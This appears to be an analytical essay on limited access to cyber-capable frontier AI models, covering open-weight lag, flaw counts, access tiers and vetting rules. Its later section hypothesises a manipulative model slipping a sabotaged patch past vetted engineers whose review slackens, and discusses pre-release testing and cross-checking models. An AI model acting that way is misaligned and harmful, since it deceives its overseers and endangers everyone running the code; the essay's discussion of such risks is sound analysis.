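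Restricting a model helps only while attackers have nothing as good. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put two leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the strongest models on cyber tasks, which is similar to or somewhat longer than the general lag of about four months. No developer can vet the users of an open-weight model, and anyone with the skill can strip out its safeguards.

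If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have caught up with it between early August and early November 2026. Anthropic opened its three tiers on 6 October, within that period, so many defenders may have got access only around the time attackers got something comparable. This estimate is rough because it rests on two models, and attackers also need hardware to run an open-weight model and the ability to use what it finds. The restriction presumably does little to slow the Chinese developers, except by making it harder for them to train on the strongest models' answers.

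The partners used their head start to find at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software between April and October. More than 33,000 of these have so far been rated critical or high in severity. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, the data come from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, though that multiple is its own guess.

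These are counts of flaws found, but a flaw stays dangerous until somebody writes a fix and users install it. A large software company can do both quickly, while a small hospital running old equipment may take months. Publishing a fix can even help attackers, who can study it to identify the flaw and then look for systems that haven't installed it. So the head start is most useful to the organisations that already had the best security teams.

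Each new model also restarts the race to find flaws. Even Firefox, a carefully maintained browser, apparently still has plenty for the next model to find. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said that successive Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs to find, but that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled what Mythos 5.1 found. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in the browser.

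Searching for flaws is also cheap. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's search of Linux, the software that runs most of the world's servers, covered 948 potential issues and cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. A government or a large criminal group could afford that with a model of similar quality, and an attacker may need only one flaw that the defenders missed. This is a good argument for giving defenders the newest model first. It is also a reason to expect that they will need early access to every later release, which they will have only as long as developers are willing to grant it.

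### The people left out

Some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. They are partly right, because Blue customers can still be refused help with work that an attacker would do unhindered.

Defenders can download the same open-weight models as attackers, so the restriction deprives them of a potential advantage rather than making them weaker than attackers. In practice they may still end up weaker, because an employer may not allow its staff to run an altered model of uncertain origin on its own code.

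The developers have mostly replied by widening access. When Anthropic announced its three tiers, it accepted that defenders need the most powerful capabilities, and it expects many companies that do defensive work to qualify. OpenAI offers defenders $1 billion in credits, according to its *Daybreak* page. It also told reporters that it was using a significant amount of its computing power to find and repair flaws in open-source software for free.

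Another reply is that approval is fast. A researcher writing in the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reported that Claude blocked his work one morning and Anthropic approved him that afternoon. He thought this sensible, since the system treats everybody alike at first and considers who they are once they have proved it. But he applied early, and for reduced safeguards on weaker models. Applicants for Red Team Access are waiting longer than the two-week target because of high demand, though those who qualify for Defense Access can use it in the meantime.

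Individuals cannot apply for Red Team Access. A small testing firm without one of the standard industry credentials has to show a business registration at least a year old, two testers with certificates in offensive security and a redacted example of recent work. These rules would keep out both a criminal who set up a company last week and a gifted, self-taught tester who works alone. The classical authors accepted such exclusions without discussion because outsiders had no claim on the oracle. With Red Team Access, the excluded person may be competing for the same contracts as a firm that has access.

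Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes AI companies as a new centre of power because they help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Both companies also sell their own security products, which makes this power more of a problem. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a customer's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, even if the customer is a security firm that has built its business on Claude. Anthropic seems to have recognised the difficulty early. In April it suggested that an independent body with members from industry and government might be the best home for such work in the medium term. So far the US government helps with reviews only in the top tier.

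The restrictions could be marketing, since scarcity makes a product look impressive. TechCrunch reported in the spring that OpenAI had criticised Anthropic for limiting Mythos and then limited its own cyber model. AppSec Santa takes this as a sign that the industry no longer doubts the problem, but OpenAI may have been copying a rival's sales policy. The count of verified flaws is better evidence that the danger is real, though the count also comes from Anthropic.

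### Vetting and manipulation

Checking a user's identity reduces the risk that she will misuse the model, but not the risk that the model will mislead her. A passport and a selfie establish who she is, and an industry certificate shows that she can attack a computer system. None of them shows whether she would notice a false but persuasive explanation, and the persuasion experiments suggest that she shouldn't trust her own judgment of whether she would.

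A vetted user is also more useful to a manipulative system than an ordinary customer, because she may be able to greatly extend its reach. If an engineer who maintains an operating system approves a patch that a model wrote, the model's code runs on millions of computers. The patch could fix one flaw and quietly leave another in place. This case is hypothetical and requires a model with aims of its own, or someone who has tampered with the model.

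Claude Security requires a person to approve each suggested fix before the software applies it. But with tens of thousands of flaws to fix, few reviewers can give each patch the attention that the 2012 paper assumed a panel of experts would give, and a long run of good patches would encourage them to check less carefully.

Developers try to catch such behaviour before release. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic judged the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations to be low. The tests cover the model whoever uses it, so they protect vetted engineers and the public equally.

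Software has one advantage over medicine or diplomacy, which is that other people and machines can test a patch quickly. Armstrong's idea of putting the same question to several oracles that can't communicate is practical here. An engineer could ask GPT-6 Cyber to examine code that Claude had written, if she had access to both. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs found by Mythos 5.2 were missed by every other frontier model the firm tried. So a second model would catch many faults but miss some, and an engineer whom either company had turned down would have to use a weaker one.
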